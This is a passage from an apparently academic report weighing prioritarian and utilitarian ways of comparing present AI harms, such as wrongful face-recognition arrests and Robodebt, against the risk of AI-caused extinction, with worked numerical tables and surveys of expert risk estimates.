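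### Views on which a shared fate matters

To make a shared fate matter in itself, we have to do something to each outcome's total before taking the expected value. Adler and colleagues describe a family of "transformed" views that do this. In each outcome we add up everyone's g-scores as an ex post prioritarian would, but then apply a second increasing function, h, to the total:

Transformed value = Σₛ p(s) × h( Σᵢ g(wᵢ(s)) )

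If h is a straight line, the result is ordinary ex post prioritarianism. If h flattens as the total rises, as a square root does, the view is averse to catastrophe because it gives extra weight to very low totals. If h gets steeper as the total rises, the view favours risks in which people die together.

Fleurbaey's method takes the expected value of each outcome's equally distributed equivalent, and its h gets steeper. With square roots, the equivalent is the square of the average root of people's levels. In Bovens's correlated risk, the three people always share the same level, so the equivalents are 0, 1 and 1, with an average of 2/3. With anti-correlated or focused risk, every outcome has one person at 0 and two at 1, so the average root is 2/3 and the equivalent is 4/9. Fleurbaey's method ranks correlated risk above the other two and level with regulation, because an outbreak that kills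 everyone leaves nobody worse off than anybody else.

Applying a square root to the total instead reverses the ranking. Correlated risk scores about 1.15, anti-correlated and focused risk both score 1.41, and regulation scores 1.57. Neither method distinguishes anti-correlated from focused risk, so both leave out the ex ante prioritarian's objection to one person bearing all the risk.

These views can considerably change how extinction compares with present harm. The table below gives the break-even number of victims on each view in the 1,000-person example, where a 1% risk of death for everyone is weighed against certain harm to some of the disadvantaged. All the prioritarian views use the square root for g. In the left column each person faces a separate 1% risk, while in the right column everyone lives or dies together.

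| | Separate risks | Shared fate |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Ex post prioritarian | 24 | 24 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 18 | 18 |
| Fleurbaey's method | 24 | 18 |
| Square root of the total | 24 | 28 |
| −1 divided by the total | 24 | 48 |

Fleurbaey's method agrees with ex post prioritarianism when the risks are separate. When everyone shares one fate, it gives almost the same number as ex ante prioritarianism. Ex ante prioritarianism gives the risk less weight because each person is unlikely to die, whereas Fleurbaey's method does so because people would die together. On the most catastrophe-averse view in the table, preventing the present harm would have to spare 48 people to be as good as removing the risk, which is more than a utilitarian requires. The verdict can therefore depend more on whether a shared fate matters, and in which direction, than on the choice between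 ex ante and ex post prioritarianism.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* offers an argument for a catastrophe-averse view. It discusses an upper bound of two in 100 million on the probability of a global catastrophe. Most people accept a personal risk of that size without thinking about it, but for eight billion people it comes to 160 expected deaths. The paper argues that even counting expected deaths is too weak a test, because rational people are averse to risk, as buying insurance shows. To call such a risk negligible, we would have to show that expected deaths were considerably below one.

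The comparison with insurance supports less than it seems to. People insure their houses largely because losing money hurts more when they have less of it, and a well-being scale based on judgements about gambles already accounts for that. Applying a flattening h adds a further aversion to low totals for society as a whole, which someone who buys insurance could consistently reject.

Rheinberger and Treich also emphasise a problem with transformed views, which is that the right choice can depend on people it does not affect. Suppose two people can either face a gamble, with an even chance of both being at 0 or both being at 1, or have 0.45 each for certain. A third person's level is the same either way. On Fleurbaey's method with square roots, the gamble is better if the third person is at 0, but the certain 0.45 is better if the third person is at 1. An ex post prioritarian would choose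 the certain 0.45 in both cases, and an ex ante prioritarian would choose the gamble in both.

An extinction would not avoid this problem, because it would not affect the lifetime well-being of people who died long ago. Anyone who uses a transformed view has to explain why the well-being of people in the Middle Ages should not bear on how much we spend on AI safety, or accept that it should. Rheinberger and Treich also object that ex post approaches can conflict with the ex ante Pareto principle and ignore unequal chances. Bovens and Fleurbaey replied to these two objections in a 2012 article, *Evaluating Life or Death Prospects*.

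### Are people averse to catastrophe?

Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. They define catastrophe aversion as preferring the risk whose death toll varies less when the expected number of deaths is the same. Of the 19 results they list, only three showed catastrophe aversion, 13 showed the opposite preference, and three were mixed.

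Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When asked how to spend a fixed safety budget, 23% preferred preventing large accidents.

Some of the other results are weaker evidence than they look. L. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked 53 people how to share a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave each islander with an independent 10% risk of death. Giving all the serum to half of them would leave that half with a 5% risk and the others with 15%. All but one chose equal doses, which Rheinberger and Treich count as accepting catastrophe because equal doses make the number of deaths more variable. But the variance is 9 with equal doses and 8.75 with unequal ones, a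 difference that hardly anyone would notice. Their answers about which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly. They seem to have chosen as an ex ante prioritarian would, out of concern for equal chances.

The wording of the question also matters. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, an outbreak threatens 600 people. One programme has a certain result, and the other offers a one in three chance that nobody dies and a two in three chance that everybody does. When the results were described as lives saved, 72% of people chose the certain result, but when they were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. James Druckman later gave people both descriptions at once, and 43% chose the certain result.

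One of the three findings of aversion came from a study of nuclear accidents by Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues. Another came from 22 senior French officials, whose responsibility for local safety may have influenced their answers. The third came from a study in which 100 of 118 people would sacrifice one person to save 99 others rather than let all 100 face an independent 1% risk. Keller and Sarin failed to reproduce this third finding, as 42 of their 53 participants preferred to let all 100 face the risk.

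All the choices were hypothetical, and most concerned fewer than 1,000 lives. Cass Sunstein compared a much larger risk, a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths, with the certain deaths of 200 people. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Sunstein argued that the government should prioritize the larger threat, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. A prioritarian of either kind could agree if the survivors would live in a ruined country, but not because of the number of deaths alone.

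Sunstein also worried that people would give the catastrophic risk the lowest priority, since they often neglect improbable disasters. Psychologists have proposed a related explanation called "psychophysical numbing", in which people become less sensitive to each additional death as the number of deaths grows. If that is why participants thought a single large accident less bad than many small ones, their answers reflect difficulty grasping large numbers. The surveys would then give us little reason to adopt a view like Fleurbaey's, on which dying together makes deaths less bad, though they give us no more reason to adopt a catastrophe-averse view.

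## Do present AI harms fall on particular people with certainty?

In the 1,000-person example, the government knew which 20 disadvantaged people AI would harm. Real governments rarely know this. They may be certain that AI will harm somebody, or even about 20 people, without being certain that it will harm any particular person. The difference matters to ex ante prioritarians, who give extra weight to concentrated losses, but not to utilitarians or ex post prioritarians.

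Harms that have already happened are certain, but a policy can only prevent future harms. Somebody has to forecast how many of those there will be and who will suffer them.

### Could anyone have named the victims?

Wrongful arrests after false face-recognition matches are among the best documented AI harms. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, by Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), lists 14 known cases in the United States. One is the case of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. In 2019 and 2020, somebody impersonated bank customers in Maryland and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face-recognition software and replied with Williams's name. Detectives thought Williams looked like the suspect and didn't check where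 she had been. She had never been to Maryland. She spent six months in jail and lost her job.

Nobody could have identified Williams as a victim in advance. Her arrest depended on a stranger's face, a software match and detectives who skipped the obvious checks. Nobody could have identified Christopher Gatlin or a Florida man named Dillon in advance either. Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he didn't commit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Dillon told police that he had been more than 300 miles from the crime. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* presents the software match as the key evidence that police used against his alibi.

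The true number of cases is probably higher than 14. Yu and Wessler say police in Maryland hid their use of face recognition from the court that issued the warrant for Williams, and other forces may have done the same. Their list also leaves out Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a federal judge let his lawsuit go ahead in November 2026, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

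Most of the known victims are Black. Even if all 14 were, that would be roughly one in three million Black Americans (assuming a population of a little over 40 million) over the six and a half years between the first and last arrests on the list. If the true number of victims were a hundred times higher, the risk would still be only about one in 30,000. The risk varies widely from person to person, and someone whose photograph is in no database that police search faces none. But for most people it is far smaller than a 1% risk of extinction.

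Some false matches do less damage. Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters. The Federation of American Scientists says that staff confronted innocent customers, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods, and searched an 11-year-old girl. A policy that prevented such mistakes would help a great many people a little, and no one would learn who most of them were.

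Victims are easier to predict when a fixed rule determines who is harmed. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple automation rather than AI, estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, then demanded money back from people whose real earnings had been uneven. In 2021, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Anyone with the government's records could have done the same arithmetic beforehand and listed the people likely to receive a demand.

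The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal is an intermediate case. Tax officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made many of them repay large sums. Harsh rules and human decisions caused much of the harm, but AI contributed through a self-learning model that scored applications for risk. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model used nationality as a factor. The tax authority could use the scores to identify the families it was most likely to investigate, but not to predict which of them it would ruin.

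Content moderators and data workers come closest to the 20 known victims in the example. They look at violent and abusive material so that platforms can remove it or AI systems can learn to recognise it, and their employers can identify them by name. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that a psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Kenya who were suing over their work. These diagnoses don't give a reliable rate, because people who sue aren't a random sample of moderators, but each moderator's risk is clearly far higher than one in 30,000.

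The example also assumes a harm that takes nearly two-thirds of a person's lifetime well-being. The deaths of the Iranian schoolgirls that Branko Marcetic cites are at least that bad. Six months in jail and a lost job are terrible, but they probably reduce most people's lifetime well-being by less than that. Milder harms would raise every break-even number, whichever view we take.

### Twenty victims nobody can name

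Suppose, as an added illustration, that AI will still harm exactly 20 of the 100 disadvantaged people, lowering their well-being from 25 to 9, but nobody knows which 20. Each of the 100 now has a 20% chance of ending up at 9 and an 80% chance of staying at 25, so each person's expected well-being is 21.8.

Ex ante prioritarians who use the square root give each of these people a score of √21.8, or about 4.67, instead of 5. The loss is about 0.331 per person, or 33.1 for all 100, compared with 40 when the government knew who the victims would be. The 1% extinction risk still counts as a loss of 35.9, so ex ante prioritarians now remove that risk, whereas before they protected the 20. Ex post prioritarians still count the harm as a loss of 40 and the extinction risk as a loss of 48, so they also remove the extinction risk, as they did before.

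Governments often know something about who is in danger without having a list of names. The next table shows what happens as the group containing the 20 victims gets larger.

| Where the 20 victims will come from | Risk to each person in the group | Ex ante loss | Ex post loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known group of 20 | 100% | 40 | 40 |
| A known group of 30 | 67% | 36.4 | 40 |
| A known group of 40 | 50% | 35.1 | 40 |
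| All 100 disadvantaged people | 20% | 33.1 | 40 |
| *For comparison: the 1% extinction risk* | *1%* | *35.9* | *48* |

The ex ante verdict changes once the group has more than 32 people, when each person's risk is a little over 60%. The government therefore has to know fairly precisely, though not exactly, who the victims are. Moderators in a very harmful workplace might face risks that high, but people who might be wrongly arrested after a false match do not.

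With the square root, spreading this harm out can lower its ex ante weight by at most a fifth. The verdict changes because the original totals, 40 and 35.9, were close.

The ex ante break-even number rises from about 18 victims to about 21.6 when the victims could be any of the disadvantaged, while the ex post numbers don't change. In a world of eight billion people with the same proportions, the ex ante number rises from about 144 million to about 173 million.

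With −1/w, which gives the worse off much more priority, not knowing who the victims will be removes more than half of the harm's weight and raises the break-even number from 1.4 to 3.9. But ex ante prioritarians who use this function still protect the 20, because the victims' starting level is so low that the harm still weighs more than five times as much as the extinction risk.

### Identified by whom?

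Economists and philosophers distinguish identified victims, whom we can point to, from statistical victims, whose number we can predict but whose names we can't. Thomas Schelling drew the contrast in 1968, observing that the public readily sends money to save a particular sick child but hardly reacts to news that worse hospitals will cause slightly more deaths.

Ex ante prioritarians don't quite share this attitude. To them, knowing who someone is matters only if that person also has a higher probability of harm. Suppose we know the names and faces of all 100 disadvantaged people. If each has a 20% chance of harm, the ex ante loss is 33.1, the same as if we didn't know who they were. Giving them more weight because we have seen their photographs would need a different justification.

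The probabilities depend on who assesses them. Bovens gives the example of choosing between two admission tests, each of which would select two of three applicants. One is highly reliable, and the other leaves much to chance. To someone who knows the applicants' skills, the reliable test is a focused risk, because the weakest applicant is certain to fail. Someone who knows nothing about the applicants would give each of them a one in three chance of failing that same test. Bovens thinks we should clearly choose the reliable test, so he doesn't regard focused risk as always worse.

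Robodebt raises the same difficulty. The scheme's victims were largely identifiable from the government's records, but they were statistical victims relative to what a minister knew about individual claimants. If ex ante prioritarians use the minister's probabilities, an agency can make a planned harm count for less by not checking its own files. They could avoid this by using the evidence an agency could reasonably obtain, but they would then have to say how much checking is reasonable, and the answer could decide close cases like the 1,000-person example.

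New information can also reverse an ex ante prioritarian's choice in a way they can foresee. Suppose the official facing the 1,000-person choice doesn't know who the 20 victims are, but a study due next week will identify them. Today the official prefers to remove the extinction risk. Next week, whoever the victims turn out to be, the official will prefer to protect them, even though nobody's fate will have changed. An ex post prioritarian would remove the extinction risk both before and after the study.

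Defenders of the ex ante approach can reply that it matters whether a person had a chance. Before the study, the official can tell each disadvantaged person that they will probably be fine, but afterwards nobody can honestly say this to the 20. Yet AI was already going to harm those 20 when the official reassured them. The value of the reassurance depends on whether a person benefits from a chance that exists only because of the official's ignorance.

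### One person under two descriptions

Suppose police in a city of a million adults will wrongly arrest exactly one of them this year because of a false match. Ana is one of those adults, and as far as anyone knows she is as likely as any other to be the victim, so her risk is one in a million. But "whoever police will wrongly arrest" is certain to suffer the harm, and that person may be Ana. Anna Mahtani's *The ex ante pareto principle* (2017) argues that a person's prospects can depend in this way on how we describe the person.

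The puzzle comes from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. The ancient Greeks called a bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and a bright object in the morning sky Phosphorus. Both were the planet Venus, but people who didn't know this could rationally believe something about Hesperus that they didn't believe about Phosphorus. Probabilities can also depend on how a person or thing is described, and so can a person's expected well-being.

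In *Frege's puzzle and the ex ante Pareto principle* (2020), Mahtani describes a doctor expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda, with one dose of a medicine they both need. Reception reports that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones will be late. The doctor doesn't know which surname belongs to which patient and thinks both possibilities are equally likely. A full dose would give a patient a well-being of 10, half a dose 4, and no dose 0. The doctor can give the full dose to whoever came first or split it between them. The well-being levels below are Mahtani's, and the square-root scores are added.

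| | Alice and Belinda expect | Ex ante score | Ms Smith and Ms Jones expect | Ex ante score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the first to arrive | 5 and 5 | 4.47 | 10 and 0 | 3.16 |
| Split the dose | 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 |

An ex ante prioritarian recommends treating the first patient to arrive if the doctor thinks of the patients by their first names, but splitting the dose if the doctor thinks of them by their surnames, even though the patients, the probabilities and the priority function are the same. An ex post prioritarian recommends splitting the dose in both cases. Treating the first to arrive leaves one person at 10 and the other at 0 in both possible outcomes, so it scores 3.16 whatever we call them, which is lower than the score for splitting the dose.

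Mahtani argues that using ordinary names, which refer to the same person whatever happens, doesn't solve the problem, because we can name anybody we can describe. If we call the future victim of a wrongful arrest "Frances", we have a name for someone who is certain to suffer. Familiar names can also leave us unsure whether two people are the same. George Orwell and Eric Blair were one man, but a reader who is unsure of that will have different expectations of the two.

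We might instead choose the descriptions that matter most morally. Mahtani objects that this would be a moral choice, whereas the ex ante Pareto principle was supposed to rest only on concern for each person's prospects. The objection may trouble ex ante prioritarians less, because they already make a moral choice when they decide how much priority to give the worse off. They could make another about which descriptions to use, but they would still have to defend it.

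Mahtani's own answer is "supervaluationist", a term from the study of vague language for the view that a vague statement is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. Similarly, on her account, the ex ante Pareto principle makes one policy better than another only if it is better under every admissible set of descriptions. A set is admissible if the decision-maker knows that each description in it fits exactly one person and that together they cover everybody. In the doctor's case, treating the first to arrive is better for both patients when they are described by their first names, but it is worse for Ms Jones. So it doesn't count as better on the ex ante Pareto principle, and neither does splitting the dose.

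Mahtani also considers counting a policy as better if it is better under at least one set of descriptions. This rule is nearly equivalent to utilitarianism. There is almost always some irrelevant fact that the decision-maker doesn't know, such as the order in which people cut their first teeth. A description such as "the third to cut a tooth" is then equally likely to fit anyone, so everyone described in this way has the same average prospects. Whichever policy has the higher total gives all of them better prospects.

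Mahtani works out the supervaluationist answer for the ex ante Pareto principle and says that the problem extends to other principles that use expected well-being. This report extends her answer to ex ante prioritarianism. In the original 1,000-person example, the government knows who the 20 victims are. With people described by their ordinary names, protecting the victims scores 9,464.1 and removing the extinction risk scores 9,460. With all 1,000 people described by the order in which they cut their first teeth, each has an expected well-being of 92.18 if the government removes the risk and 91.80 if it prevents the harm, so removing the risk scores higher, by about 9,601 to 9,581. Because the ranking depends on how people are described, a supervaluationist ex ante prioritarian can't recommend either option.

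This will happen whenever ex ante prioritarians want to depart from utilitarianism. The policy with the higher total always scores higher under the tooth-order descriptions, so a policy with a lower total can never score higher under every set of descriptions. A supervaluationist ex ante prioritarian can therefore agree with the utilitarian or say nothing, but can never overrule the utilitarian to protect the disadvantaged. Anyone attracted to the ex ante view because it protects the disadvantaged needs a different answer to Mahtani's puzzle. *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle* (2024) rejects the appeal to supervaluation even for the Pareto principle, and Mahtani accepts that supervaluation weakens the principle.

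How we describe people makes no difference when everyone is in the same situation. If a catastrophe would take every person from 100 to 25, each has the same 1% risk whether we call them Ana or the third person to cut a tooth. In the 1,000-person example, the score of the extinction risk changes only when the descriptions mix the better off with the disadvantaged. The ex ante weight of the harm to the 20 is more sensitive to descriptions, because it can change even when we redescribe only the disadvantaged.

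### Is catastrophe still a small risk?

The example sets the risk of extinction at 1%. Many recent estimates are higher, but they often measure different things.

The most systematic recent figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts, experienced forecasters and the public in May and June 2026. In the survey, a catastrophe is an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will cause such a catastrophe by 2100 if it progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and a 10% chance if by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

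Some people who work on AI give much higher figures. Evan Hubinger's estimate drew wide attention in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports it alongside the 10–20% given by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. In *Will AI kill us all*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) lists even higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. A 2023 survey of AI researchers appears in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

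| Whose estimate | What it covers | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| Median expert, rapid AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Hinton | Extinction | No date | 10–20% |
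| Hubinger | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | No date | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Within three years | 70% |

The estimates differ partly because their definitions do. The median expert in the 2026 survey gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continues as usual. A catastrophe there could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, either of which is far short of extinction. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Tom Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research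 at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano expects that most people could die if that happened, but a probability of losing control is still not a probability of those deaths.

Selection also matters, since people who work on AI safety may have chosen the work because they were already worried. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, attendees' average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023.

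Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such percentages. Hinton partly agrees, saying in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that anybody who gives such a figure is "just making a wild guess". In the same article, Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, calls catastrophe much less likely than nuclear war, while the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts its probability at 99.99%. Nobody can check these numbers against a record of past extinctions, which is a good reason to distrust their precision but not to settle on a number close to zero.

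Prioritarians of both kinds need to know each person's chance of dying. The 2026 survey doesn't give this directly, but we can put limits on the average person's chance. If there is a 10% chance of an event that kills between a tenth of humanity and all of it, the average person's chance of dying is between 1% and 10%. The median expert's figures for 2030 imply an average risk of between 0.1% and 1% if progress is rapid, and between 0.008% and 0.08% if it is slow.

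With the square root and 20 known victims, the thresholds for removing the extinction risk were 0.83% ex post and 1.1% ex ante. If the victims could be any of the 100 disadvantaged people, the ex ante threshold falls to about 0.92%. The slow-progress figures for 2030 are far below all these thresholds, and Hubinger's estimate is far above them. The rapid-progress figures for 2100 range from about the same as the thresholds to roughly ten times as high. However, a death decades from now would usually reduce a person's lifetime well-being by less than the example assumes.

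"Small" therefore fairly describes the risk in the slow-progress forecasts, but not a 10% chance of mass death this century, let alone the figures that Irving and Williams give. Axios points out that almost nobody would accept a one in ten risk from a plane or a medicine. It also reports that AI has become much more capable of working on its own over the past year, including on speeding up AI research, so the slow-progress forecasts alone are a poor basis for policy.

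The lowest of these figures, a 0.008% chance of death, is one in 12,500. Even if there had been a hundred times as many wrongful arrests through face recognition as the ACLU knows of, a Black American's risk of one would be less than half that. For this harm, ex ante prioritarians can't favour the people at risk of wrongful arrest on the ground that their risk is concentrated, because each person's risk of dying in a catastrophe is higher. They can still favour this group because many of its members are already badly off.

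## Who counts as worse off: people harmed now or people a catastrophe would kill?

A poor adult who loses income to AI seems worse off than a healthy ten-year-old in a comfortable home. But if a catastrophe killed the child, the child would have lived only ten years, while the adult might have lived 75. Prioritarians therefore have to say whether "worse off" refers to how people are doing now, how the rest of their lives will go, or how their lives go as a whole.

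The three measures can identify different people as worse off. In their American simulation, Hammitt and Treich value each year of life at the natural logarithm of the person's income in thousands of dollars, then add up the years. A year on $41,000 is worth about 3.7, and a year on $22,000 about 3.1. The next table applies this rule to three invented people. The child and the older adult live on $41,000 and would have lived to 75 if a catastrophe had not killed them. The worker is 40 and has always lived on $22,000, but AI halves that income for the next 20 years, and the worker dies at 75.

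| | Yearly well-being now | Still to come | Whole life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child, killed at 10 | 3.7 | 0 | 37 |
| Adult, killed at 60 | 3.7 | 0 | 223 |
| Worker, harmed at 40 | 2.4 | 94 | 218 |

If we go by present condition, the worker is worst off, because the other two are doing well until the catastrophe comes. If we count only the future, the child and the older adult are equally badly off, since neither has any life left. Over whole lives, the child is by far the worst off, and the older adult is slightly better off than the worker. On these figures, anyone on $41,000 whom the catastrophe killed before the age of about 59 would be worse off over their whole life than the worker.

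Adler defends the whole-life measure, which he calls "lifetime welfarism". On this view, an early death matters only because it changes the lifetime well-being of the person who dies or of the people left behind. Someone who dies young with a lifetime well-being of 9 is as badly off as someone who reaches old age at the same level.

The levels in the 1,000-person example already cover whole lives. If a life at level 100 consists of 75 equally good years, a life at level 9 is worth less than seven of those years. The 20 victims are therefore worse off than a comfortable child killed at ten, who would be at about 13. If the harms were milder, more of the people killed in a catastrophe would be worse off than the people AI harms now.

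### Why count whole lives?

Prioritarians object when utilitarians let a gain to one person make up for a slightly smaller loss to somebody much worse off. This objection doesn't apply when the gain and the loss fall on the same person, as when someone gives up their evenings to study. Philosophers call this difference the separateness of persons.

Adler argues that we lose sight of the boundaries between people if we apply the priority function to each moment rather than to each life. Suppose we can take some well-being from Keith today and give it either to Keith next year or to Jarrell today. If Keith next year and Jarrell today would be at the same level of well-being, both transfers get the same score. The score also leaves out the rest of their lives, so it makes no difference whether Keith has been much luckier than Jarrell.

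Some good things also can't be judged from a single day. If Ahmed adopts a goal today, how much that adds to his life depends on whether he works towards it and achieves it. Looking at longer stretches, such as five years, makes this less of a problem, but then we have to decide where each stretch begins, and dividing a life at 21, 26 and 31 seems no better than dividing it at 22, 27 and 32.

Anyone who weights each year separately also needs a rule for the years a person loses by dying early. With g(w) = −1/w, every year of life adds a negative number to the score, so without such a rule, someone who died at ten would score higher than someone who lived to 75.

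Adler doesn't extend the argument to all animals. Suppose a farmer has enough feed for only one of two cows this week, and one of them has gone hungry more often in the past. Adler thinks this history shouldn't affect which cow gets the feed, because a cow can't regard its earlier meals as making up for hunger now.

Derek Parfit raised a related doubt. Our memories, desires and character change over the years, so a 60-year-old may have only weak psychological links to a happy childhood. If AI ruins that person's old age, it may seem harsh to give them less priority because they were happy at eight. Adler replies that the childhood still counts if they can recognise it as part of their own life, even if it now feels remote. He adds that a theory of well-being could rate a psychologically disunited life as less good.

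The philosopher Dennis McKerlie objects with a case in which immigrants who once suffered terrible poverty now own shops in a neighbourhood whose native-born residents are poor. The shopkeepers may have had worse lives overall, yet many of us would want to help the residents first. Adler answers that a given amount of money does more for someone who is short of it, so a lifetime prioritarian could often help the residents too. Adler's answer explains why helping the residents may do more good, but not why their claim would be stronger if both groups stood to gain the same lifetime well-being. In that case, a lifetime prioritarian would have to help the shopkeepers.

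If two people stand to lose equal amounts of lifetime well-being to AI harms, a lifetime prioritarian would protect the one with the worse life overall, even if the other is in greater distress today.

### How age and income change the value of a person's safety

John Harris and others have argued that everyone should have a chance of a reasonable span of life, or "fair innings", before anyone gets extra years. Neither version of prioritarianism sets such a threshold, but both give more priority to the young than utilitarianism does. Hammitt and Treich illustrate this with a life of two periods, youth and adulthood. Suppose each period is worth 1, and anyone who survives youth is almost certain to survive adulthood.

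Saving a young person secures two periods of life, compared with one for an adult, so utilitarians value a cut in the young person's risk twice as much as the same cut in the adult's. Ex post prioritarians who take the square root of lifetime wellbeing compare a rise from 0 to 2 with a rise from 1 to 2. The square root rises by 1.41 for the young person and 0.41 for the adult, so they value the cut in the young person's risk 3.4 times as much.

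For ex ante prioritarians, the ratio is 2/√p, where p is the young person's chance of surviving youth. The ratio is 2.01 if that chance is 99% and 2.83 if it is 50%. It exceeds the ex post ratio only if the chance is below about 34%. A young person who will probably survive can expect nearly as good a life as the adult, so an ex ante prioritarian has little reason to give them extra priority. An ex post prioritarian instead considers how little the young person will have had if they die.

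Ex post prioritarians can give the young more priority than utilitarians do and still put adults first. If youth is worth 1, adulthood is worth 10 and only half of those who survive youth also survive adulthood, utilitarians value a young person's safety at 0.6 times an adult's. Ex post prioritarians who take the square root of lifetime well-being value it at 0.93 times an adult's.

The American simulation shows the same difference between the two versions. For people on median incomes, the value of safety falls with age in almost the same way under utilitarianism and ex ante prioritarianism, whether γ is 1 or 2. Ex post prioritarianism places noticeably more value on safety for the young. Adler ran a similar simulation for utilitarianism and ex post prioritarianism, with five ages and five income groups. The table shows the value of the same small cut in risk for four of the groups, relative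 to its value for the poorest 60-year-olds.

| | Utilitarian | Ex post, γ = 1 | Ex post, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 20, poorest fifth | 2.8 | 5.3 | 12.2 |
| Age 20, richest fifth | 5.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Age 60, poorest fifth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Age 60, richest fifth | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

With γ = 2, an ex post prioritarian values a poor 20-year-old's safety about 12 times as much as a poor 60-year-old's, whereas a utilitarian values it less than three times as much.

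Air pollution raises the risk of death more for older people than for younger ones. Extinction would kill people of every age, so ex post prioritarians would usually regard the average death in an extinction as worse than the average death from air pollution.

The differences also affect how much a government should spend. Hammitt and Treich calculate spending limits for policies that reduce the risk of death by an average of one in 100,000, with everyone paying the same amount. If the policy protects everyone equally, a utilitarian would spend up to $48 per person and an ex post prioritarian with γ = 2 up to $78. If only the poorest fifth get the protection, the utilitarian limit falls to $32 but the ex post limit rises to $98. If only the youngest fifth get it, the utilitarian limit is $71 and the ex post limit is $178.

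Conventional cost-benefit analysis, which values safety by what people would pay for it, favours the rich far more than any of these views. In Hammitt and Treich's simulation, it values a given cut in risk about 30 times as much for a 40-year-old in the richest fifth as for one in the poorest. According to Duke Law's *A more ethical approach to valuing government policies* (2026), Adler thinks protection from deadly risks should not depend on what people can afford.

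### Can ex post priority favour preventing extinction more than utilitarianism does?

In the original 1,000-person example, with g(w) = −1/w, the break-even number was 6.75 victims for ex post prioritarians and 43.5 for utilitarians. But the ex post prioritarian number can be the higher of the two if the catastrophe leaves people with very little lifetime well-being.

Suppose the catastrophe would reduce everyone to the same low level. The risk is still 1%, and the present harm still lowers each victim from 25 to 9. The table gives the break-even number of victims, using −1/w for both versions of prioritarianism.

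| Level at which the catastrophe leaves everyone | Utilitarian | Ex post | Ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 52 | 14 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 55 | 33 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 57 | 68 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 57 | 139 | 1.8 |

If the catastrophe leaves everyone at a well-being level of 1, ex post prioritarians remove the risk even if that means AI harms all 100 disadvantaged people. They count the risk as a loss of 9.87 and the harm as a loss of 7.11. Utilitarians protect the 100 people, because the harm reduces total well-being by 1,600 units and the risk reduces it by 915 in expectation. Ex ante prioritarians also protect them, because they count the risk as a loss of only about 0.13.

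A fall from 100 to 1 takes away about six times as much well-being as a fall from 25 to 9, but an ex post prioritarian who values well-being w at −1/w counts it as nearly 14 times as bad. An ex ante prioritarian evaluates each person's expected well-being, which for a better-off person falls only from 100 to 99.01.

The ex post number exceeds the utilitarian one when the catastrophe leaves everyone below about 2.4. With the square root, the ex post number stays lower throughout the example. Even if everyone fell to 0, it would be 47.5 and the utilitarian number would be 57.8.

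A catastrophe could hardly leave everyone at 1, because on a scale where 75 good years are worth 100, a level of 1 is nine months of life, and everyone would have to be a baby. Suppose instead that 80 of the 900 better-off people are babies whom the catastrophe would leave at 1, and everyone else ends up at the levels in the original example. The ex post number rises from 6.75 to about 17.6, while the utilitarian number rises only from 43.5 to 44.7 and the ex ante number barely changes. The ex post number would exceed the utilitarian one only if more than 300 of the 1,000 people were babies.

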